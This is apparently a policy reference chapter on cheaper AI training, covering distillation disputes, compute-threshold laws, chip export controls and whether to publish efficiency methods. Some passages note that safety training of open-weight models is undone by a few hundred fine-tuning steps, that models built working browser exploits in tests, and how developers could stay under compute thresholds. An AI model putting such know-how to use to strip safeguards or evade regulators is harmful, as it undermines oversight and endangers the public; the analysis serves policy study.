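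In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by covertly distilling US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claim and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

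Xian's argument rules out pretraining K3 on Fable's answers, but it is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used those answers in post-training, which can take days or even minutes. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, according to its own announcement, and older Claude models had been available for much longer. The officials had not published evidence that would settle the matter.

China's government defended the practice more openly than the companies did. In September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory, its commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already countered in July by accusing US companies of training on Chinese models' outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses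 US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Some developers choose not to distil their rivals' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Microsoft (2026) says that it pretrained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text. A company with that much data and compute can do without a rival's model, but that is less realistic for a small group.

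### Can followers keep up?

The most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered an explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, including examples that hundreds of human experts write for each skill. Competitors can copy such data by querying a model's public interface, but they can't copy training settings or small refinements to a model's design that way. Patel reasons that if those settings and refinements were driving progress, catching up would be harder than it has been.

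In April, Anson Ho had asked in an Epoch AI newsletter, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete through distillation, talent and other means. Talent matters for Patel's argument because engineers who change employers bring knowledge that an interface doesn't reveal, such as which settings worked and which experiments failed. Developers also publish many of their designs. A short lag could therefore mean that methods spread easily too, so it doesn't by itself show that data is the main driver.

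Other evidence is mixed. In the small September 2026 experiment described earlier, newer public datasets saved more compute than newer recipes did, which fits Patel's view. Magic's result points the other way. It suggests that a company can gain a large advantage from changes to architecture and training that rivals can't infer from its models' outputs. ByteDance's reported sacrifice suggests that distillation speeds up progress, but one company's choice can't show by how much.

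A better test would be whether the four-month lag changes as copying gets harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against copying in 2026. If Patel is right and their defences work, the lag should grow. If it stays the same, followers probably have other ways to keep up.

Followers may also be catching up in dangerous abilities. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model to selected organisations in April because of its skill at hacking.

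### What $1,000, $1 million and $100 million buy

The next table converts three budgets into compute at $2.95 per H100-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100. Each budget covers a single successful training run with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Budget | Training compute | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens |
| $1 million | 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 64 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
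| $100 million | 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 640 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens |

About $1,000 is now enough to train from scratch either a model that beats GPT-2 or a narrow model that does well on selected benchmarks. Neither is nearly as capable as a current assistant. At this budget, the cheapest way to get a capable model is to download an open-weight one and adapt it. The same $1,000 would pay for nearly 50 training runs like the one for s1, which started from an existing model.

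What $1 million buys depends heavily on the training recipe. SmolLM3's main run, which produced a useful but small 3-billion-parameter model, would take most of the budget. Magic's recipe would match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base on held-out text for half the budget. Few groups can do what Magic did, and turning a base model into an agent would cost extra, but a well-informed small company can now aim for results that recently required tens of millions of dollars.

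A budget of $100 million would pay for a training run slightly larger than Llama 3.1 405B's, or about 15 runs the size of Reflection AI's Beam. The largest pretraining run cited in the previous section would cost roughly ten times as much at the same price for compute. Magic estimates that matching the model it trained for $4 million would cost slightly more than $100 million with DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe.

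## Rules and export controls that rely on training compute

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute. As compute requirements fall, developers can build more capable models without crossing these thresholds, though growing budgets also lead more models to exceed them. For example, the model Magic trained for about $4 million took roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It outperformed every open base model Magic tested, but used only about a sixth of the compute at which EU law presumes a model is risky, and about a sixtieth of the threshold in the two state laws.

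### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators wanted to identify the developers of potentially dangerous models before anyone could test the models. Developers can usually estimate a large run's compute in advance because they have to reserve the chips. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give two ways to make the estimate. One uses the hardware (the number of chips, their speed and how long they run), and the other uses the model's architecture, as in C = 6ND.

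Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups. At the chip speed and November 2026 price used earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $20 million and 10²⁶ about $205 million. Compute roughly tracks capability, as scaling laws imply, and outsiders can check a developer's figure against chip purchases or cloud bills. California's law requires officials to consider similar points when they review its definitions: whether a developer can tell before training that the law applies, how complex that decision is, and whether other people can verify it.

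The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above that size. The order set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

### The laws and bills in 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". These developers must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and safety, including the risk of losing control of the model. A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026). The EU's 2026 amendments did not change that figure.

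A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the article lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for doing so.

The Commission's guidelines also normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Developers of distilled models, and of quantised ones,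 which store their parameters less precisely to save memory, must also count the original model's compute. The rules can therefore still cover a small, efficient version of a large model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA's archive copy of the law as enacted, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50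 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

New York's RAISE Act began with different rules. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

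The clause never took effect. Legislators passed an amendment in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), and the governor signed it. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one much closer to California's, with the same 10²⁶ threshold, the same $500 million revenue test and no mention of distillation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

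Both state laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company that downloads a very large open-weight model and adapts it with a little compute therefore doesn't seem to qualify.

Members of Congress have proposed several federal versions. In autumn 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models for government testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER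 Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and developers above it would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they were reducing catastrophic risk enough. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in this top group.

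Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days provisionally or 90 days with a full written finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes this as the only power any federal official would have to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Because the bill defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, the Secretary couldn't use this power on a dangerous model trained with less.

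The Senate was working on its own draft in September. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override state laws.

| Rule | Status | Training compute | Company test for heavier duties | Who can change the compute threshold |
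|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | None | Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Legislature, with yearly reports from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending, two levels | Commerce Department, upwards only |

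There is very little evidence so far about whether these rules reduce risk. The EU's duties for model developers began in August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the first official summary of reported incidents isn't due until January 2027. Even several years without an incident causing more than 50 casualties would be weak evidence that the rules work, because such incidents might be rare without any law.

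### How a fixed threshold ages

According to the best estimates from released models, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3-fold to 10-fold or more each year. The table applies the 3-fold and 10-fold rates to capabilities that today require exactly the European or American threshold amount of compute, and it assumes the price of compute stays constant.

| Compute needed today | After two years at 3× a year | After two years at 10× a year |
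|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP ($20 million) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ ($2.3 million) | 10²³ ($205,000) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP ($205 million) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ ($23 million) | 10²⁴ ($2 million) |

Followers need a little longer to match the capabilities of the very largest runs with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest pretraining run mentioned earlier took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A follower could match it with less than 10²⁶ after about 18 months at the slower rate or 8 months at the faster one.

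Meanwhile, training budgets have been growing. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will rise every year.

A fixed threshold can therefore become too broad and too narrow at once. It covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time, while the best model a developer can build below it keeps improving. Regulators have to keep lowering the threshold if they want it to mark a constant level of danger, but keep raising it if they want to cover only a few leading companies.

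American legislators have mostly chosen to focus on the leading companies. In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledge that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The FRONTIER Act goes further in the same direction. It would let Commerce Department officials raise the threshold but not lower it. They would review it at least every two years, considering advances in algorithmic efficiency, and try to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. Those advances make the same capability available for less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

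### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main academic case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would lead to a notification and closer examination, including tests of the model, and the results would determine what precautions the developer has to take. They consider compute better for this purpose than the other available measures, partly because test results come only after training and the number of users is unknown until after release.

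Sara Hooker, who then led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. At the time, no released model was known to have reached the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, so the rule addressed hypothetical future risks and did not address existing harms.

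Hooker's examples include Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. The two differ less in training compute than in size, because developers trained Llama on more data. Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens imply about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens imply 7.2 × 10²³. Training compute therefore fell about fivefold between the two models, which came out about seven months apart.

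Much of the disagreement depends on which of the compute filter's mistakes matter more. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to file some paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, no later stage corrects the error because nobody examines the model. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore works best when dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest training runs and a regulator mainly wants early warning of them. It works less well for developers who reach the same capabilities later with less compute.

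Compute thresholds are particularly likely to miss specialised models. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of the protein program, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even the threshold for biological models in Biden's order, 10²³ FLOP, was over 30 times higher.

Hooker's objection has grown stronger since 2024. Reflection AI's Beam and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each took less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold. Magic's comparison implies that pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so whether that model crosses the threshold could depend on how regulators count the compute used for the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into it. A model close to the best open-weight models can therefore stay below the lower of the two thresholds, and the filter would miss it if it were dangerous. These figures don't show that any of the models named here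 is dangerous.

### Post-training and inference

The thresholds were set when pretraining took nearly all the compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways of gaining capability with less new training compute: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, expanding a smaller one, and using more compute for each answer. Any of them could keep a capable system outside the rules, depending on which compute regulators count toward the thresholds.

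The current rules address part of this. The EU counts cumulative compute, and an explanatory passage in the Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The American rules count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a small amount of extra training can change a model a great deal. In the s1 experiment, about 10¹⁹ FLOP of extra training more than doubled a model's score in a mathematics competition. Under the EU's one-third rule, the researchers would have become responsible for a new model only if they had used over 100,000 times as much compute.

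None of the rules counts inference, the compute that a finished model uses to produce answers, and reasoning models use a lot of it. The estimate cited earlier suggests that reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in training compute on some tests. If so, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform as well on those tests as a non-reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the non-reasoning model would cross the EU's threshold.

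In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that governance based on training thresholds could fail if developers mainly add inference after release, because the same trained model becomes more capable whenever a user pays for more computing. If developers mainly use inference during training, to generate examples or run reinforcement learning, a rule that counts all training activity can still cover that inference.

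More training compute also doesn't guarantee a better model, so a regulator who ranks models by compute can put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training.

### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold on a schedule, and all four texts in the table provide for some kind of review. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell 10-fold a year, the EU would have to cut its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP within two years to keep covering the same capability. A model starts to count as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP, so almost every general-purpose model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Regulators would have to supervise anyone with about $200,000 to spend on training.

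Regulators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker also favoured thresholds that change as the field advances. This keeps the regulators' workload manageable, but as the record rises, a new model can fall below the threshold even if it has the same dangerous capability as one that the rules covered a year earlier.

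Testing capabilities directly would address the risk itself, and the EU's definition of systemic risk already allows for it. But thousands of developers publish models, and seriously testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires scarce experts and sometimes secret information, so somebody has to decide which models to test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory but still use a compute threshold to choose the models. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only with better prompting, further training or more inference. Testing an open-weight model after release is too late, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

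In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. A company's spending changes less abruptly than the compute used to train each model, and many of the risks come from how a company works, including how it protects its models and uses them internally.

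California and New York base their financial tests on revenue, which leaves out a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the FRONTIER Act for fixing this weakness, which its writer had criticised in the June draft. The fix is partial, because a laboratory with no revenue would have the basic reporting duties but not the heavier ones, which would apply only to laboratories with both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue.

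Company tests also leave out cheap training, almost by design. The previous section's highest estimate for the cost of Magic's whole project, $90 million, is less than a tenth of the spending that triggers the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties. Such tests suit risks that arise first at the largest developers, but they do little about developers that follow later with the help of efficiency gains.

Counting the stronger model's compute would stop a developer from presenting a distilled model as a small, independent project. This works well when a company distills its own model, because it knows how much compute both models used. It is much harder to apply when a developer distills a rival's closed model. The developer may not know how much compute the rival used, and if it broke the rival's terms of use, it has a reason to deny copying. A developer may also copy a stronger model unintentionally,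 by training on web text that includes the model's output.

A strict version that counted the teacher's training compute toward the student would also catch harmless models. Phi-1, a small model that writes short Python programs, would pass 10²³ FLOP from the compute used for GPT-3 alone. New York's repealed clause avoided this by setting a $5 million minimum, enough to buy about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the price used here. That minimum would also have exempted s1, which cost about $20 to train, and almost any other cheap distillation. The clause would have covered large companies compressing their own models but few of the newcomers that distillation helps most.

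These remedies have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. A regulator could use compute to find the largest training runs, company size to assign the most expensive duties, and a power like the EU's to designate smaller models when tests or incidents raise concerns. The American texts lack this power, which matters most as training gets cheaper.

### Chip export controls

The United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls apply to the hardware, so they don't depend on knowing how much compute a particular model took. They are meant to limit the total compute Chinese developers can use.

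The first version of the US chip export controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US barred H800 sales to China in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and many people took its low cost as proof that the controls had failed or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure and said they had encouraged China to develop its own chips.

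Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already answered the argument from DeepSeek in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). Amodei described V3 as roughly what one would expect from the normal fall in costs, since it came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Amodei argued that companies put such savings into training better models rather than spending less, because more capable models are worth so much. On this view, greater efficiency makes every chip more useful, and the side with more chips stays ahead. Amodei expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, and thought that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei had an interest in the outcome.

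DeepSeek trained V3 on chips designed to comply with the first version of the controls, so V3 is weak evidence against the later versions. It does suggest that the original rule restricted the wrong property of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money, which suggests that the controls had some effect.

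By late 2026 Chinese developers were close behind. Open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. But a short delay doesn't prove that the controls failed. Suppose that leading developers' training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves tenfold, so that effective compute grows 50-fold. A follower with the same methods and growth but 1/r of the compute is then behind by

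12 × ln r / ln 50 months

With a fifth of the leader's compute, the follower is about 5 months behind. Without efficiency gains, the same shortage would put it a year behind. When efficiency improves rapidly, a short lag can therefore reflect a large gap in chips.

The gap in actual training runs may be much larger than fivefold. The largest pretraining run used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 60 times the figure implied for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A gap that large would mean a delay of nearly 13 months. If both estimates are right, a lag of only four months needs another explanation, such as distillation or better methods. Compute figures for the leading closed models are too uncertain to confirm the size of the gap.

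Amodei's prediction about reinvestment has held up well. The largest known run used more than ten times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, even though training had become much more efficient. American companies still had the most capable public models in late 2026, as the prediction implied. This is consistent with the claim that chips determine who leads, but those companies also had more revenue and many of the most experienced researchers.

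The effect of the controls themselves is harder to judge, partly because the US government kept changing them. It restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the much faster H200 case by case. It had also withdrawn a broader rule before the rule took effect. That rule would have controlled exports of the parameters of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to chips, or with strict controls throughout.

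Chip controls probably do more to limit the largest training runs and the number of copies of a model that a country can run than to stop a follower who wants one older capability. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 11 days on 256 H100s. A follower can rent that many chips in a country where the controls don't apply, or smuggle them in, since it needs far fewer than a leading laboratory.

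## Whether to publish, restrict or prepare for more efficient training

Compute thresholds and chip controls do little about a small developer that uses efficient methods to repeat an older result. Some people therefore ask whether researchers should publish those methods at all. Their worry is a dual-use argument, the kind that applies to any knowledge with both good and bad uses:

1. Open curation methods and datasets reduce the cost of training a capable model.
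2. Lower costs let more people and organisations train one.
3. Some of them will use it to cause serious harm.

The conclusion that publishing such work makes serious harm more likely follows only if the people in question couldn't get an equally dangerous model more easily.

The claim about cost has good support, at least for small models. In the September 2026 experiment described earlier, switching from a 2019 public dataset to a 2025 one was worth 12 times the compute. A single publication matters much less. Suppose that a method with multiplier m stays secret for ever, while everything else continues to cut compute requirements by a factor of k a year. An actor with a fixed budget then reaches a given capability later by

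12 × ln m / ln k months

| What stays secret | Multiplier | Delay if requirements fall 3× a year | Delay if they fall 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FLUX pipeline, for someone who has DCLM | 1.5 | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |
| A stronger curation method | 3 | 12 months | 5.7 months |
| All the progress in public datasets from 2019 to 2025 | 12 | 27 months | 13 months |

The last row is hypothetical, since nobody can take back those datasets. The other rows show the most that withholding one method could achieve, because they leave out the possibility that someone else finds an equivalent method.

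Lower training costs almost certainly mean that more people can afford to train a model, but most of those people have no wish to hurt anyone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 29 organisations that had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. It is not known how many organisations or individuals would both want to cause mass harm and have the skill to train a model.

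The claim about harm rests mostly on judgement. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) because there are enough terrorist groups and other bad actors in the world to safely assume that some will attempt attacks. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks would happen. The nearest thing to recent evidence is "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also thinks the strain on the people who respond to such flaws looks like the system working, since defenders were putting more effort into finding and fixing them. The number of disclosed flaws doesn't measure damage, let alone damage from models that attackers trained themselves.

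### Easier ways to get a dangerous model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best ones are not far behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score and the release of that model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

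Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in at least one dangerous ability, cyber skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the top open-weight model matched the score that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. A general index can therefore understate how long a particular capability takes to spread. Trends over several years are even harder to measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks to measure them, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

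Waiting for training to become affordable takes longer than any of these lags. If a capability first cost $100 million to train and the cost fell tenfold a year, someone with $1 million could afford to train it after two years. Even at the 60-fold annual rate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the wait would be about 13 months. The same person could have downloaded a comparable model after three to seven months.

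Downloaded models can do damage without further training. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that, in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on a popular web browser for about $1,000 each. Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but this protection is easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make it permanent and reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid them.

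A malicious actor could also pay to use a closed model, though the provider might notice and close the account. Or the actor could steal one, as Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to do. Models can also leak in much simpler ways. In 2023, Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers who asked for it.

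Training is therefore not the obstacle for most people who might misuse AI in late 2026. This is the best-supported objection to the dual-use argument, but it depends on someone continuing to publish the weights of strong models.

### When the ability to train still matters

Developers sometimes withhold a model because of what it can do, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos model. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. As long as no comparable weights are public, an outsider has to steal such a model or train one. If every leading developer withheld its strongest models, and open-weight developers did the same, how long the restriction lasted would depend on the cost of training.

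Cheaper training also makes it harder for developers to collectively keep dangerous models private. Suppose each developer able to build a certain dangerous model independently has a 90% chance of keeping its weights private. With five such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With 20, it is 88%. The 90% figure is invented, but the effect doesn't depend on its exact value. Efficiency gains can therefore give people access to a dangerous model they could never train themselves, because more developers are able to build and publish one.

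Some actors want a model that nobody supervises, for instance a government that doesn't trust foreign providers. Open weights on private hardware usually meet that need, unless the developer has removed the relevant knowledge or the task calls for a specialised model that nobody has released. Specialised models can be cheap to train. At the price used in this reference, the compute for AlphaFold 2 would cost about $6,000, so expertise and data are the limits for a group that wants a comparable biological model.

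### The case for publishing

Universities and small companies can't buy the data that large developers use, so public corpora such as DCLM and FineWeb are often the only good training data they have. Open releases of weights are no substitute, because none of the 16 notable ones Mozilla examined included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If academics also stopped publishing their recipes, newcomers would have to work out for themselves how to build a training set, while the largest companies would carry on as before.

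Smaller countries and speakers of less common languages also benefit from open methods. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Mozilla campaigns for openness and chose examples that support its case. They show that people use open methods for work that companies neglect, but they don't show how large the benefit is.

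Safety research also depends on open data. O'Brien and colleagues, whose results appear below, used DCLM to train several models from scratch and see what happens when dangerous material is left out. At the price used here, each model would cost about $47,000 to train. They could not have used a closed model because they had to control what went into the training data.

The most serious objection to publishing a method is that its inventor can't take it back if it turns out to help with something terrible. A developer who waits can still publish later. For model weights, Pilz and colleagues recommend that developers compromise by giving only responsible researchers access. This works badly for curation methods, which often fit into a few pages that any recipient could pass on.

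The case for publishing general-purpose curation methods still looks stronger than the case for restricting them. The benefits are visible, and one more paper would let a small actor build its first dangerous model a few months sooner at most. That actor can probably download a better model already. Method papers also carry less risk than weights, so a government that restricted only the papers would be restricting the slower way to get a dangerous model. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

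### What secrecy achieves

Leading companies keep their efficiency research secret mainly for commercial reasons, and the secrecy is incomplete. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that new methods were still spreading, mostly through employees who changed jobs. Other methods leak or are rediscovered independently. Peter Barnett's catalogue of pretraining innovations suggests that rediscovery often takes few resources.

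Secrecy still has some effect. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency among developers of smaller models, which suggests that useful knowledge and data don't spread evenly. If several methods stay secret at once, the delays in the table above add up.

Companies decide what to hide according to its commercial value. They have a strong reason to hide a better way of training a customer-service model, but little reason to hide a small tool that interests only biologists. Secrecy also makes oversight harder, because a regulator who doesn't know how efficient the best methods are can't tell what a developer could build below a given compute threshold.

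Secrecy makes most sense for methods with few good uses. A filter that picks out educational web pages helps nearly everyone who trains a language model, but one tuned to collect the most useful text for making a pathogen more dangerous would help very few legitimate users and could save a malicious one a lot of work. In the data selection experiments described earlier, gains were larger for models with a single narrow purpose. That is a reason to take the risk of a pathogen filter seriously, although nobody has measured how much one would help an attacker.

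### A proposal to ban efficiency research

The most restrictive response comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is chiefly concerned with AI escaping human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (about $2 million of compute at the price used here) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility.

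The treaty would also restrict research, in four areas:

- ways of training general-purpose AI that significantly raise its capability or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs;
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs.

An international body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which they would have to prevent. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations.

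Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they defend this one because limits on compute stop working if efficiency keeps improving. They estimate that 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If compute requirements fell threefold a year, the rate the draft uses, the same chips could reach the same capability in 81 days two years later. A month after the draft was published, Scher estimated a 20-fold yearly rate for catch-up progress, which would cut the time to less than two days. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. This part of the argument follows from the measured trends, but whether superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify the ban is a judgement on which experts differ enormously.

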